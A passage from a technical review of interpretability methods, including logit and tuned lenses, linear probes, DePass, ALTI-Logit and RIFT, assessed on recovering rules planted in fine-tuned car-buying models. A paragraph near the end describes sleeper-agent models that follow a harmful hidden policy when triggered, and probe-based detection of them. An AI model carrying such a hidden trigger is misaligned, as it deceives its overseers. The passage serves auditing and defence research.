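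Zhong and colleagues apply the lens at the last position, just after "Purchase Recommendation (yes/no):". They give GPT-5.1 the top tokens at each layer and a note on where the yes/no decision settles. For the used BMW and the model that buys only used cars, they print part of the output for five of the 26 layers (numbered 0 to 25).

| Layer | Some of the highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | full stop (145.0), comma (131.0) |
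| 3 | start-of-text marker (98.5), "The" (40.5) |
| 12 | "yes" (24.5), start-of-text marker (19.5), "Yes" (14.8) |
| 24 | "yes" (35.0), "YES" (18.1), "Yes" (16.8), "no" (16.4) |
| 25 | "yes" (20.9), "1" (16.2), hyphen (15.8) |

"Yes" ranks first by layer 12, about halfway through the network. None of the printed tokens is "condition", "used" or any other field or value.

"Yes" may come first at layer 12 because the prompt ends with "yes/no", rather than because the model has already decided. The printed example fits both explanations, since it is a car that the model accepts. If "yes" also came first at layer 12 for a rejected car, it would reflect the wording of the question and not the decision.

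### No step back to the inputs

The lens formula contains the vector at one position and the output matrix. It has no term for the word "used" or the price, so it can't show how much each contributed to an answer.

Suppose $c$ is 1 for a used car and −1 for a new one, $k$ is 1 for a white car and −1 for a black one, and $u$ is a direction that favours "yes". Model A puts $c\,u$ at the last position and model B puts $k\,u$ there. For a used white car, both vectors equal $u$, so the lens produces the same list of words for both models. But the slopes differ, because the output changes with $c$ but not $k$ in model A, and with $k$ but not $c$ in model B.

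Gradient saliency supplies this missing step by measuring how the logit difference $\Delta$ changes with each token's embedding. At the last layer, $\Delta$ equals the lens's score for "yes" minus its score for "no".

The lens also repeats information that GPT-5.1 already has, because GPT-5.1 is given the model's answers for ten cars and the clearest result from the lens for each car is that answer. A readout that only repeated the labels would carry no conditional mutual information, so by Zhong and colleagues' bound it could not help the best possible predictor. The strength of the preference might add something if the models were uncertain about cars near a threshold, but they seldom are. The agent found by Claude Code's search flagged any prediction with less than 95% confidence, and the flag rarely appeared.

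Reading the lens at earlier positions probably wouldn't solve the problem. In the test wording, "used" comes just before "condition", so at "used" a good language model should give "condition" a high probability whatever its buying rule. The field's name would appear because of the sentence's grammar. Other decompositions of the residual stream do trace contributions back to individual input tokens, by tracking what attention carries from one position to the next.

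### Residual-token similarity

Residual-token similarity, which *Pando* calls res_token, replaces the output matrix with the table of input embeddings. For a residual-stream vector $h$ and a token $v$ with embedding $e_v$, it computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot e_v}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_v \rVert}.$$

The *Pando* paper is not entirely clear about which tokens residual-token similarity scores. Its list of methods describes comparing residual activations with "input token embeddings", which suggests a score for each word in the car's description. The appendix on prompts instead describes a list, for each layer, of the 30 vocabulary tokens most similar to the vector at the last position. The web version repeats the first description. The README for the released code gives only the name "residual token similarity", which fits either description.

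The two descriptions may not conflict, because "input embeddings" can also mean the model's whole input embedding table, which covers every token in the vocabulary. The appendix is also more specific about what GPT-5.1 received, so the list of 30 vocabulary tokens is more likely to be correct.

That version can be very close to the logit lens. Many models use one table both for reading tokens in and for scoring them at the output, so that $e_v$ is also the token's output direction. The final normalisation, in its simplest form, rescales $h$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant $g_i$. The two scores for token $v$ are then

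$$\text{lens}_v = a \sum_i g_i \, h_i \, e_{v,i}, \qquad \text{sim}_v = \frac{b}{\lVert e_v \rVert} \sum_i h_i \, e_{v,i},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on $h$ but are the same for every token. Both are inner products of the same two vectors. They can rank tokens differently only because of the constants $g_i$ and because the cosine divides by the length of each token's embedding.

The length of a token's embedding can change its rank. Let $h$ be $(3, 4)$, let "yes" have the embedding $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "the" the embedding $(4, 0)$, and let the constants $g_i$ be 1. The inner products are 5 for "yes" and 12 for "the", so the logit lens ranks "the" first. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so residual-token similarity ranks "yes" first. Cosine similarity removes the advantage of tokens with long embeddings, but it doesn't show which input produced the vector.

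If Gemma-2-2B uses the same table for input and output tokens, the logit lens and residual-token similarity, two of the six white-box methods in *Pando*, are nearly the same method. Their accuracies differ by less than a point in every setup, but this is weak evidence of this overlap, because SAE gradients have similar accuracy and are a very different readout. If the tables are separate, the cosine similarity measures whether the vector resembles a token's input embedding, and the lens measures how strongly the vector promotes the token as output.

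Under the other description, "used" and "white" would each get a score, which would at least connect the readout to the inputs. A high score would mean that the vector still contains some information about the word, but it wouldn't show that this information affects the answer. A low score could simply mean that attention had changed the information into another form.

### Scores for field names

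The logit lens variant that scores field names gives each field a number, so Zhong and colleagues could apply the same diagnostics to it as to the gradient methods. Their table labels the result "logit lens", but the command they released to reproduce it runs this variant.

Field identity explains 0.468 of the variance in these scores. The field's value adds 0.002, and whether the rule uses the field adds 0.023. This is almost the reverse of the pattern for RelP.

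| Field | AUC | Average score, not in rule | Average score, in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.54 | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| Year | 0.52 | −2.6 | −2.3 |
| Condition | 0.62 | −4.0 | −3.3 |
| Colour | 0.22 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| Horsepower | 0.65 | −5.3 | −5.2 |
| Seats | 0.51 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Drivetrain | 0.37 | −8.5 | −8.3 |
| Interior | 0.44 | −9.7 | −9.2 |
| Brand | 0.47 | −9.9 | −9.5 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.60 | −10.2 | −9.9 |

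The fields rank in the same order in both columns. Price scores higher when it is irrelevant than any other field does when it is relevant. An investigator who trusted these scores would tend to name price and year for every model.

Pretraining probably explains the order. Before its training on cars, Gemma had learned from general text which words are common and which tend to follow a prompt like this one. Training a rule into the model changes only some attention matrices, not the output matrix, so all 80 car models largely keep the same word tendencies. In a later account of the work, Zhong and colleagues say the non-gradient tools produce similar output whatever the rule.

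Every field scores slightly higher when the rule uses it, by 0.1 to 0.7. This could be a faint signal of which fields the rule uses, but it could also be an effect of rule depth. A field is more likely to be in a deep rule, so if something about deep rules slightly raises the scores of all field names, the same pattern would appear even if the scores didn't identify the right fields.

The AUC averages 0.50 over the ten fields, which is chance. Colour is the outlier at 0.22, so "color" usually scores lower when the rule uses it. Zhong and colleagues also attribute this to pretrained token bias. That bias explains the order of the fields but not colour's AUC, because the AUC compares colour only with itself and a bias shared by all the models would cancel out.

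Colour's average score is also 0.5 higher when it is in the rule, although most individual comparisons go the other way, so a minority of extreme scores must be shifting the averages. About 20 of the 80 models should have colour in their rule. Even on a rough calculation that counts each model once, an AUC as low as 0.22 would be unlikely by chance, whereas the AUCs for the other nine fields are within the range that chance could produce. Training on a colour rule may therefore lower the score for "color" in most models, though the reason is unclear. An investigator with one unknown model couldn't use this without already knowing that the score tends to be lower when colour is in the rule.

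### Known faults and the tuned lens

Researchers knew well before *Pando* that the lens could be unreliable. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it failed to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo models, and that keeping the last layer in place only partly fixed this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported similar trouble in BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of those models, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read, not a plausible next token.

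They also measured the lens's bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B by comparing its average prediction over many texts with the model's average final prediction. In most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence. At 5 bits, the lens gives the words the model predicts about 1/32 of the probability they should have, on a geometric average. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, even though the models are very different in size.

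One cause is that later layers add vectors whose average is not zero, and the lens leaves them out. Another is *representational drift*: the network encodes information differently at different layers, but the output matrix fits only the last one. The *tuned lens* corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

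Belrose and colleagues train these to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The training needs no labels and leaves the network unchanged. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next word better at every layer.

Zhong and colleagues used the plain logit lens, and a tuned lens might have worked better. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of the same model, as one trained on Vicuna itself. A tuned lens for ordinary Gemma might therefore have worked on the car models without the need to train a new one.

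But tuning makes the lens better at predicting the final output, which in the car task is "yes" or "no". A perfect tuned lens would show the answer at the earliest layer that determines it and would be even less likely to show "condition". Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more than the plain one does. How much any lens shows may also depend on how the models were trained, which could be tested with the retrained versions by Wang and colleagues.

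Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on directions that the model also uses. They found the residual-stream directions that most influence the lens's output, deleted them from the model, and saw disproportionate effects on the model's own output. This is causal evidence about how the residual stream affects the answer, but finding decision-relevant inputs also requires evidence about how the words affect the residual stream.

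A newer version, the *Jacobian lens*, uses gradients but has the same gap. Barez and colleagues explain that it multiplies $h_\ell$ by a matrix $J_\ell$ before applying the output matrix. $J_\ell$ holds the slopes of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at layer $\ell$, averaged over many prompts and positions. The lens shows which words a vector tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. According to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the original work claims that both lenses can find intermediate results inside a model and that the Jacobian lens does it better. The reviewers replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The gap remains because the slopes run from the middle of the network to its output. They are also averages, so they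 are the same for every car.

### Splitting the probability across layers

The logit lens gives a token's probability at each layer, such as 30% for "yes", but people often want to know how much each layer contributed to the final probability. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides that final probability exactly among the layers by applying integrated gradients to the residual stream.

Let $f(h)$ be the probability that the logit lens gives to the target word. Nguyen picks some layers, draws a straight line from the residual-stream vector at each to the vector at the next, and adds up the slope of $f$ along the line. Because integrated gradients satisfy completeness, the share of layer $j$ is

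$$\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{j-1} + \alpha (h_j - h_{j-1})\big) \cdot (h_j - h_{j-1}) \, d\alpha = f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1}).$$

Each share is the change in the lens's probability since the previous chosen layer, so the gradients are unnecessary, and Nguyen's default implementation doesn't compute them. When we add the shares, the intermediate probabilities cancel, leaving the final probability minus the probability at a baseline. Nguyen uses the average vector over the text as the baseline.

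One example asks Llama-3.2-1B for the capital of Vietnam. The model writes "Hanoi" as two tokens, "H" and "anoi". For the second token, the shares are 0.025 for layer 12, 0.015 for layer 13, 0.180 for layer 14, 0.190 for layer 15 and 0.59 for layer 16, which add up to 1. Shares can be negative. When the model writes "capital", layer 12 gets 0.959 and layer 14 gets −0.081, so the word becomes less readable at layer 14 and then recovers.

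Layer 12 was the first layer in the calculation, so its large share also includes everything that happened in earlier layers. A different choice of layers would give different shares. If the lens decodes the vector at some layer incorrectly, that layer and the next get the wrong shares, even though the total is still correct. Nguyen acknowledges that the shares leave out a layer's influence through later attention and MLP steps. The obvious test is to disable the layers with large shares and see whether the word's probability falls most. Nguyen plans this test but does not report results in the paper.

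IG-Lens produces a grid with one row for each token the model predicts. The grid looks like a saliency map, but it doesn't show which input words the model relied on. For a car decision, it would have a single row for "yes", dividing that word's probability among Gemma's 26 layers. The row might show that layer 12 mattered more than layer 20, but it would not show whether the car's condition mattered more than its price.

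### Where the lens succeeds

The lens is much better at finding an answer that the model has computed but doesn't output. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested it on family stories in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* In a short one, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The longest stories in the main test link ten such relations. In every model they tried, the lens assigned a very high probability to words for family relations at around two-thirds of the network's depth.

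The lens sometimes recovered correct answers that the model did not output. On the ten-step stories, the lens's top word was correct up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but only 10% of the time at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was partly to blame, since this model had been trained to expect a different one. *MicroLens* (2026) lists other uses of this kind, such as finding evidence that multilingual models pass through English before answering in another language.

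The secrets in Cywiński and colleagues' experiments have the same form. A model that adapts its replies to a user's gender has to represent that gender while it writes, and words like "female" are in the lens's vocabulary. An investigator only has to notice an unexpected word in the lens's output.

A planted rule is harder to find this way. When the model evaluates a used car, the vector at the last position has to favour "yes", but it doesn't have to contain the fact that condition is the deciding field. That fact is the same for every car, so it can stay in the weights that control how attention moves information, without making any word in the vocabulary more likely. A rule is more like an operation than a fact, and the logit lens can miss operations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that *function vectors*, which are directions that make a model carry out a task when added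 to its activations, can steer a model even though the logit lens can't decode them.

Curth and colleagues switched to activation patching to find out how a particular word in the story affected the answer. They changed one relation, such as "brother" to "father", and patched the original activation back in at one position and layer at a time. If patching at the changed word restores the answer, that word's information has not yet reached the last position by that layer. Repeating this across positions and layers shows when the information moves.

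### Linear probes

The lens can miss information that doesn't resemble an output word. A *linear probe* can look for any property for which there are labelled examples. It predicts the property from the activation vector as

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b),$$

where researchers learn $W$ and $b$ from the examples, and $g$ turns the result into a probability or a number. Probes recover more than lenses do, which makes them a poorer guide to what mattered.

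Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues measured this in models that answer questions about images (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). They showed a model a scene of coloured shapes and asked a question like "is there a blue sphere in the image?". They added noise to some images, because noise can change the model's answer. They trained probes to recover the noise level and facts about the scene from three readouts: the residual stream, the tuned lens's "yes" and "no" scores at every layer, and the final "yes" and "no" scores alone. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. For noise and the number of other objects, lower values are better.

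| Readout | Noise level, error | Colour of the object, accuracy | Size of the object, accuracy | Number of other objects, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, yes/no at all layers | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Final yes/no scores | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| No information | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The probe could even estimate from the residual stream how many other objects were in the scene, which nobody had asked about. The final scores had lost nearly all of this information and kept mainly the noise level, which did affect the answer. Finding a fact in the residual stream with a probe is therefore little evidence that the fact affected the decision. The same is true of the tuned lens's scores, which carried a good deal of irrelevant information even though they covered only the words "yes" and "no".

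A probe can also reach high accuracy without finding anything. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend a *control task*, in which researchers give the inputs random labels and retrain the probe. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. This matters for the ten cars in *Pando* because Gemma's residual stream has more than 2,000 coordinates, and a linear probe with that many adjustable weights can separate ten vectors perfectly under almost any labelling, including a random one. Claude Code tried probes during its search for a better *Pando* agent, and they lowered the agent's accuracy.

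To find out whether the model uses what a probe has found, researchers can remove it. *Amnesic probing* takes the probe's direction $w$ and subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} \, w.$$

In the earlier two-coordinate example, removing the colour probe's direction, $(0, 1)$, leaves a used white car's logit difference at 4, while removing the condition probe's direction, $(1, 0)$, reduces it to 0. Both probes were perfectly accurate, so only the intervention shows that the decision depends on condition and not colour. In a real network, the results are less clear because the removal may be incomplete or may damage other information.

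Interventions based on a probe's findings can also fail. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained probes to detect hazards from a model's activations, then tried to correct the model's mistakes by adding a direction to the residual stream. The probes detected hazards nearly perfectly, but the interventions did not correct the mistakes.

For some purposes, it is enough to detect that a state is present. Barez and colleagues describe work on *sleeper agents*, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then follow a harmful hidden policy. A simple linear detector, built from a few contrasting prompts that didn't include the trigger, distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUC above 0.99. Such a detector can warn of the dangerous state without identifying the words that triggered it.

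## Tracing each input token through the residual stream

The logit lens decodes the residual stream but doesn't show which parts of the prompt produced what it decodes. Another family of methods can trace this because the residual stream is a sum. If we can trace each term in the sum to a token in the prompt, we can split the logit difference into one score per token.

### Direct logit attribution

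Let $e$ be the starting embedding at the last position, $a_\ell$ and $o_\ell$ the outputs of the attention step and MLP in layer $\ell$, and $u = w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$. With the final normalisation treated as a fixed rescaling, the logit difference is

$$\Delta = u \cdot e + \sum_\ell u \cdot a_\ell + \sum_\ell u \cdot o_\ell.$$

Computing these terms is called *direct logit attribution*. A term of 3 for the attention step in layer 12 means that the step's output, added straight to the final vector, raises the logit of "yes" by 3 relative to that of "no". The method is "direct" because it leaves out how a step's output affects later layers. If layer 12 changes what layer 20 computes, the effect of that change is counted in layer 20's term.

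An attention output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions, so each $u \cdot a_\ell$ also splits by position. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use this split to convert layer contributions into contributions from input tokens. The simplest version adds up all the contributions from position 5, for example, across layers and assigns the total to the fifth token.

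Splitting by position works only if position 5 still represents the fifth word, and after a few layers it doesn't. In the phrase "in used condition", an early attention step might copy information about "used" to the position of "condition". If a later layer reads it there, the split attributes its effect to "condition", even though that word is the same for every car.

A small numerical example shows the problem. The prompt is "used white", and the model answers at the second position. The model has two layers with one attention head each, no MLPs and no normalisation, and attention copies vectors unchanged. The embedding of "used" is $(1, 0)$, the embedding of "white" is $(0, 1)$, and $u$ is $(4, 0)$, so only the first coordinate matters.

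| Step at the second position | Attention weights (used, white) | Vector added | Running vector | Added to $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 0, 1 (rounded) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 3) | 2 |

The model outputs yes, with $\Delta = 4$. In layer 2, attention goes entirely to the second position, so splitting $\Delta$ by position credits 2 to "used" and 2 to "white". But with the attention weights held fixed, replacing "white" with "black" (embedding $(0, -1)$) leaves $\Delta$ at 4, while replacing "used" with "new" (embedding $(-1, 0)$) lowers it to −4. The 2 credited to "white" came from "used", which layer 1 had copied to the position of "white".

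### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando and colleagues' remedy, ALTI-Logit, keeps track of how mixed each position has become. For every layer it estimates what share of the vector at position $i$ came from each position $j$ in the layer below. The shares for one position add up to 1. Multiplying these tables of shares from the first layer upwards gives $m_{j,s}$, the share of position $j$ that goes back to input word $s$. Each contribution to the logit then goes to the words in those proportions:

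$$\text{score}_s = \sum_\ell \sum_j (u \cdot a_{\ell,j}) \, m^{\ell-1}_{j,s},$$

where $a_{\ell,j}$ is the part of layer $\ell$'s attention output that came from position $j$.

In the example, "used" supplies 0.5 of the 2 units in the vector $(0.5, 1.5)$, or 25%. ALTI-Logit therefore moves a quarter of layer 2's contribution back to "used", which gives "used" a total of 2.5 and "white" 1.5. This is better than an even split but still wrong, because the 25% share describes the whole vector, while "used" supplied everything along the one direction that affects the answer.

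ALTI-Logit also doesn't trace the MLPs' contributions back to input tokens. It keeps whatever they add to $\Delta$ at the last position as a separate total for each layer. If an MLP combined condition and price into a verdict, ALTI-Logit would show that the MLP mattered but not which fields it had used.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on grammar. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small favors "has" over "have" by 3.1 logits, and ALTI-Logit correctly attributes this to "report". Across several such tasks, its scores matched the grammatical evidence better than gradient or deletion scores did. The simple split by position, which doesn't correct for mixing, did about as well except when the evidence was far from the verb.

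### The comparison with relevance propagation

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found an error in that grammar test. The 2023 answer key listed the first subject in the sentence as the answer, even when that subject belonged to a different verb. With a corrected key, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

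They then compared it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on 29,000 natural sentences, using each method to explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb. Each sentence counts as 1 if the subject gets the highest score of any word, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The *mean reciprocal rank* below is the average over sentences. AttnLRP is a version of LRP that also passes relevance back through the attention weights.

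| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit performs best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP performs best on Llama, both by wide margins. Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal, since the two model families have similar components. In their published Llama examples, ALTI-Logit gives much of the credit to the beginning-of-sequence token.

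This test measures agreement with grammar rather than with interventions. If the model got the verb right by relying on some other word, a method that correctly reported this would lose points. The gradient norm also does no better than chance on the larger Llama model, yet gradient saliency, nearly the same calculation, comes second in *Pando*. Rankings evidently don't carry over well between tasks, so ALTI-Logit's lead over gradients here is weak evidence of how it would do on planted rules.

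### DePass: a separate vector for each word

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, avoid ALTI-Logit's single share by tracking vectors. DePass (short for "decomposed forward pass") stores the residual stream at each position as a sum of parts, one for each word in the prompt, and carries all of them through the network:

1. At the start, the embedding at each position belongs entirely to its own word, and all other parts there are zero.
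2. Normalisation rescales every part by the factor from the ordinary run.
3. Attention moves each part separately, using the attention weights from the ordinary run.
4. Each MLP neuron produces its ordinary output, which DePass divides among the parts.
5. At the end, multiplying each word's part by $u$ gives that word's score.

The parts always add up to the real residual stream, so the scores add up to $\Delta$. In the example, the vector after layer 1 is the sum of $(0.5, 0)$ from "used" and $(0, 1.5)$ from "white". Layer 2 doubles both, and multiplying the results by $u$ gives 4 for "used" and 0 for "white", which matches the effect of the swaps.

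Steps 2 and 3 freeze the same things as two of the LRP rules. In a network without MLPs, DePass gives exactly the scores that gradient times input would give with attention and normalisation frozen. What sets DePass apart is step 4. Let $f_k$ be the direction that neuron $k$ responds to and $x_m$ the part belonging to word $m$. The word's share of the neuron's output is

$$\alpha_{m,k} = \frac{\exp(f_k \cdot x_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(f_k \cdot x_{m'})}.$$

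Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this softmax is a rule of thumb, and it can be badly wrong. Suppose a neuron's input is 3 and all of it comes from "used". In a 40-word prompt, the formula gives "used" 34% of the output and spreads the other 66% over the 39 words that contributed nothing. Dividing the output in proportion to the inputs would give "used" all of it.

The softmax nonetheless worked better in practice. On simple factual prompts with Llama-2-7B, removing the 10% of words ranked highest by the softmax cut the probability of the correct answer by 80.8%, compared with 59.4% for proportional shares. One possible reason is that proportional shares become very large when inputs nearly cancel. For example, inputs of 5 and −4.9 get shares of 50 and −49.

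### How well DePass finds the words that matter

The main test used the same factual prompts, such as "Audible.com is owned by", and the indirect-object task also used to test RelP. Hong and colleagues removed the words each method scored highest and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. On Llama-2-13B, it fell substantially further with DePass than with integrated gradients, gradient times input and several attention-based scores. In the reverse test, which kept only the top words, the methods performed about equally, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. The comparison did not include a plain gradient norm or LRP, the two approaches that lead in *Pando*.

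A printed example shows an advantage of having additive scores. For "The capital of France is", DePass explains two possible next words:

| Next word | Score of "capital" | Score of "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 8.94 | 5.06 |
| known | 6.00 | 1.80 |
| Difference | 2.94 | 3.26 |

"Capital" has the higher score in both cases, but "France" favours "Paris" over "known" slightly more than "capital" does. We can subtract one score from the other because the parts don't depend on which output word we ask about. A yes/no decision needs the same subtraction. Attention rollout, an older method that multiplies the attention matrices together, gave identical scores for "Paris" and "known".

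Another experiment tests whether it helps to trace a signal back to the words it came from, rather than use the words at the positions where it appears. Hong and colleagues put a false statement into a prompt and trained a probe to detect untruthful content in the residual stream. An earlier method, TACS, deletes the words at the positions where the probe detects such content. DePass traces the probe's output back to the input and deletes the same number of words, but picks those that contributed most. On one set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.6% correctly without the false statement and 3.3% with it. Deleting words by position raised accuracy to 16.0%, and deleting them by origin raised it to 59.2%. DePass did better than TACS in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were Qwen2 models on the same multiple-choice test.

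A word can have effects many tokens later. In one text, a sparse-autoencoder feature for climate change was active on the word "environmental", 21 tokens after "climate". DePass traced 9.4 units of the activation to "climate" and −0.7 to "environmental" itself.

### RIFT: the path of least resistance

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, use much less information. They treat the network as an electrical circuit in which every position at every layer is a junction and attention weights are the wires. The wire from position $j$ to position $i$ in layer $\ell$ has the conductance

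$$c_\ell(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{A}^\ell_{ij} + \delta_{ij}\big),$$

where $\bar{A}^\ell_{ij}$ is the attention weight averaged over heads, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, which accounts for the vector that stays in place. The resistance of a wire is $1/c$, and the resistance of a path is the sum over its wires. A word's score is 1 divided by the resistance of the easiest path from that word to the answer position. One weak link ruins a path, because a conductance of 0.01 adds 100 to its resistance.

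The search works backwards from the answer and finds the best path for every word in one sweep. The sweep took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on one processor thread. Measuring the effect of replacing each word took 4.4 seconds per prompt with Qwen3-1.7B.

In the two-word example, the lowest-resistance path from "used" moves to the other position in layer 1, at a resistance of 1/0.25 = 4, and stays there in layer 2, at a resistance of 1. Its score is 1/5, or 0.20. The path from "white" stays at its own position in both layers, with a resistance of 1.33 + 1, and scores 0.43. RIFT therefore ranks "white", the irrelevant word, first. It accounts for how strongly positions attend to each other, but not for what the attention carries or which answer is in question. The gradient norm also fails here, at 4 for "used" and 12 for "white". The example is contrived, so it shows what each method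 leaves out but not how often that matters.

Jin, Dong and Li tested RIFT on 576 prompts with Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of up to 4 billion parameters. In each prompt, they replaced each of 12 words twice with random alternatives and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. Across nine datasets, the rank correlation between RIFT's scores and the measured effects was 0.52 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. These values are high given the noise, since two different replacements of the same word agreed with each other at only 0.59 to 0.71. The table gives averages by task. "Distance" scores words higher the closer they are to the answer.

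| Task | RIFT | Distance | Attention rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Look up a value in two steps | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Recall the first of two values | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Questions on Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

In all of these tasks, the model has to copy something from the prompt, and much of RIFT's success comes from locating it. On the three artificial tasks, a score that only marked the relevant entries would reach a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, and among the remaining words RIFT's correlation falls to between 0.19 and 0.33. For the word that holds the answer, the best path almost always makes a single jump to the last position. The prompt for a car decision has no such word, and although it does contain "yes/no", a strong path from there would give no information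 about the rule.

### Why attention flow ranks words by position

*Attention flow* treats the same network as pipes and scores a word by the maximum flow from it to the answer. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, it ranked the tested words exactly from earliest to latest, regardless of their meaning. Llama showed a weaker but still strong tendency to do the same.

Jin and colleagues explain this by counting routes. Attention only looks backwards, so information moves forwards through the text, and an early word has more places to stop on the way. From position $s$ to the answer at position $t$ in a network of $L$ layers there are

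$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

routes. With 28 layers, that makes 28 from the previous word and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a word 100 places back. If every wire had the same conductance $c$, attention flow would be $c\,(t - s + 1)$, which depends only on position. RIFT would give every word the same score, $c/L$, because adding more routes doesn't make the best one any easier.

A ranking by position would be useless on the car models because the test sentence always begins with the year, colour and brand and ends with the price. If Gemma behaved like Qwen3, attention flow would rank the year tokens above the price tokens in every model. Field identity would then explain nearly all the variation in attention flow's scores, much as it dominates the logit lens scores.

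### Decisions that frozen weights hide

Like RelP with frozen attention, ALTI-Logit and DePass give no credit to a word that affects the decision only by changing how much attention other words receive. Suppose the last position attends to the price with weight 0.9 when the car is used and 0.1 when it is new. The price's vector would add 5 to $\Delta$ at full weight, and everything else adds −2. Then $\Delta$ is $0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 2.5$ for a used car, so the answer is yes, and $0.1 \times 5 - 2 = -1.5$ for a new one, so the answer is no. For the used car, ALTI-Logit and DePass credit the price with 4.5 and the condition with nothing, even though the condition decides the answer. RIFT misses this effect too, because its score for "used" depends on how much attention "used" itself receives. An ordinary gradient includes the effect, though saturated attention can make it look small.

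DePass also freezes the MLP neurons, so it misses facts that matter because they keep a neuron off. For example, a neuron might be active only when a car is both used and cheap. For a used, cheap car, DePass divides the neuron's output between the two facts, which is reasonable. For a used, expensive car, the neuron outputs zero, so the price gets no credit through it, even though lowering the price would change the answer. Averaging over several cars helps if the neuron is active for some of them, but it wouldn't help with the attention example, where condition gets no credit for any car.

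### No place in the *Pando* ranking

None of the 18 agents that Zhong and colleagues tested used ALTI-Logit, DePass, RIFT or attention flow, and the later retest by Wang and colleagues didn't include these methods either. Claude Code's search tried attention weights and dropped them, but raw attention weights are not the same as any of the four. It is therefore unknown how this family would rank against RelP and gradient saliency.

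It's hard to predict how well DePass would do. Its frozen attention would hide any part of a planted rule that works through the query matrices, but RelP freezes much of the same computation and still comes first. DePass scores also have signs, so they could show whether "used" counts for or against buying, which the norms in *Pando* can't.

DePass might also avoid gradient saliency's bias towards long numbers. It can treat several tokens as one part, which gives a different result from adding up their scores. Llama splits "Catalonia" into two tokens that score 6.16 and 1.27 separately, but the whole word scores 6.38. DePass could treat a five-digit price as one part in the same way.

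## Sparse-autoencoder gradients and circuit tracing

*Pando* tested SAE gradients and circuit tracing, and neither did reliably better than the ten examples alone. Both methods work with features like those of a sparse autoencoder, which divides the residual stream by concept, whereas ALTI-Logit and DePass divide it by the words it came from. An investigator might use such features to find, for example, that one for a car's condition raised the score for "yes".

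### Dividing the gradient among features

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns a residual-stream vector $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{h}$ of the vector:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

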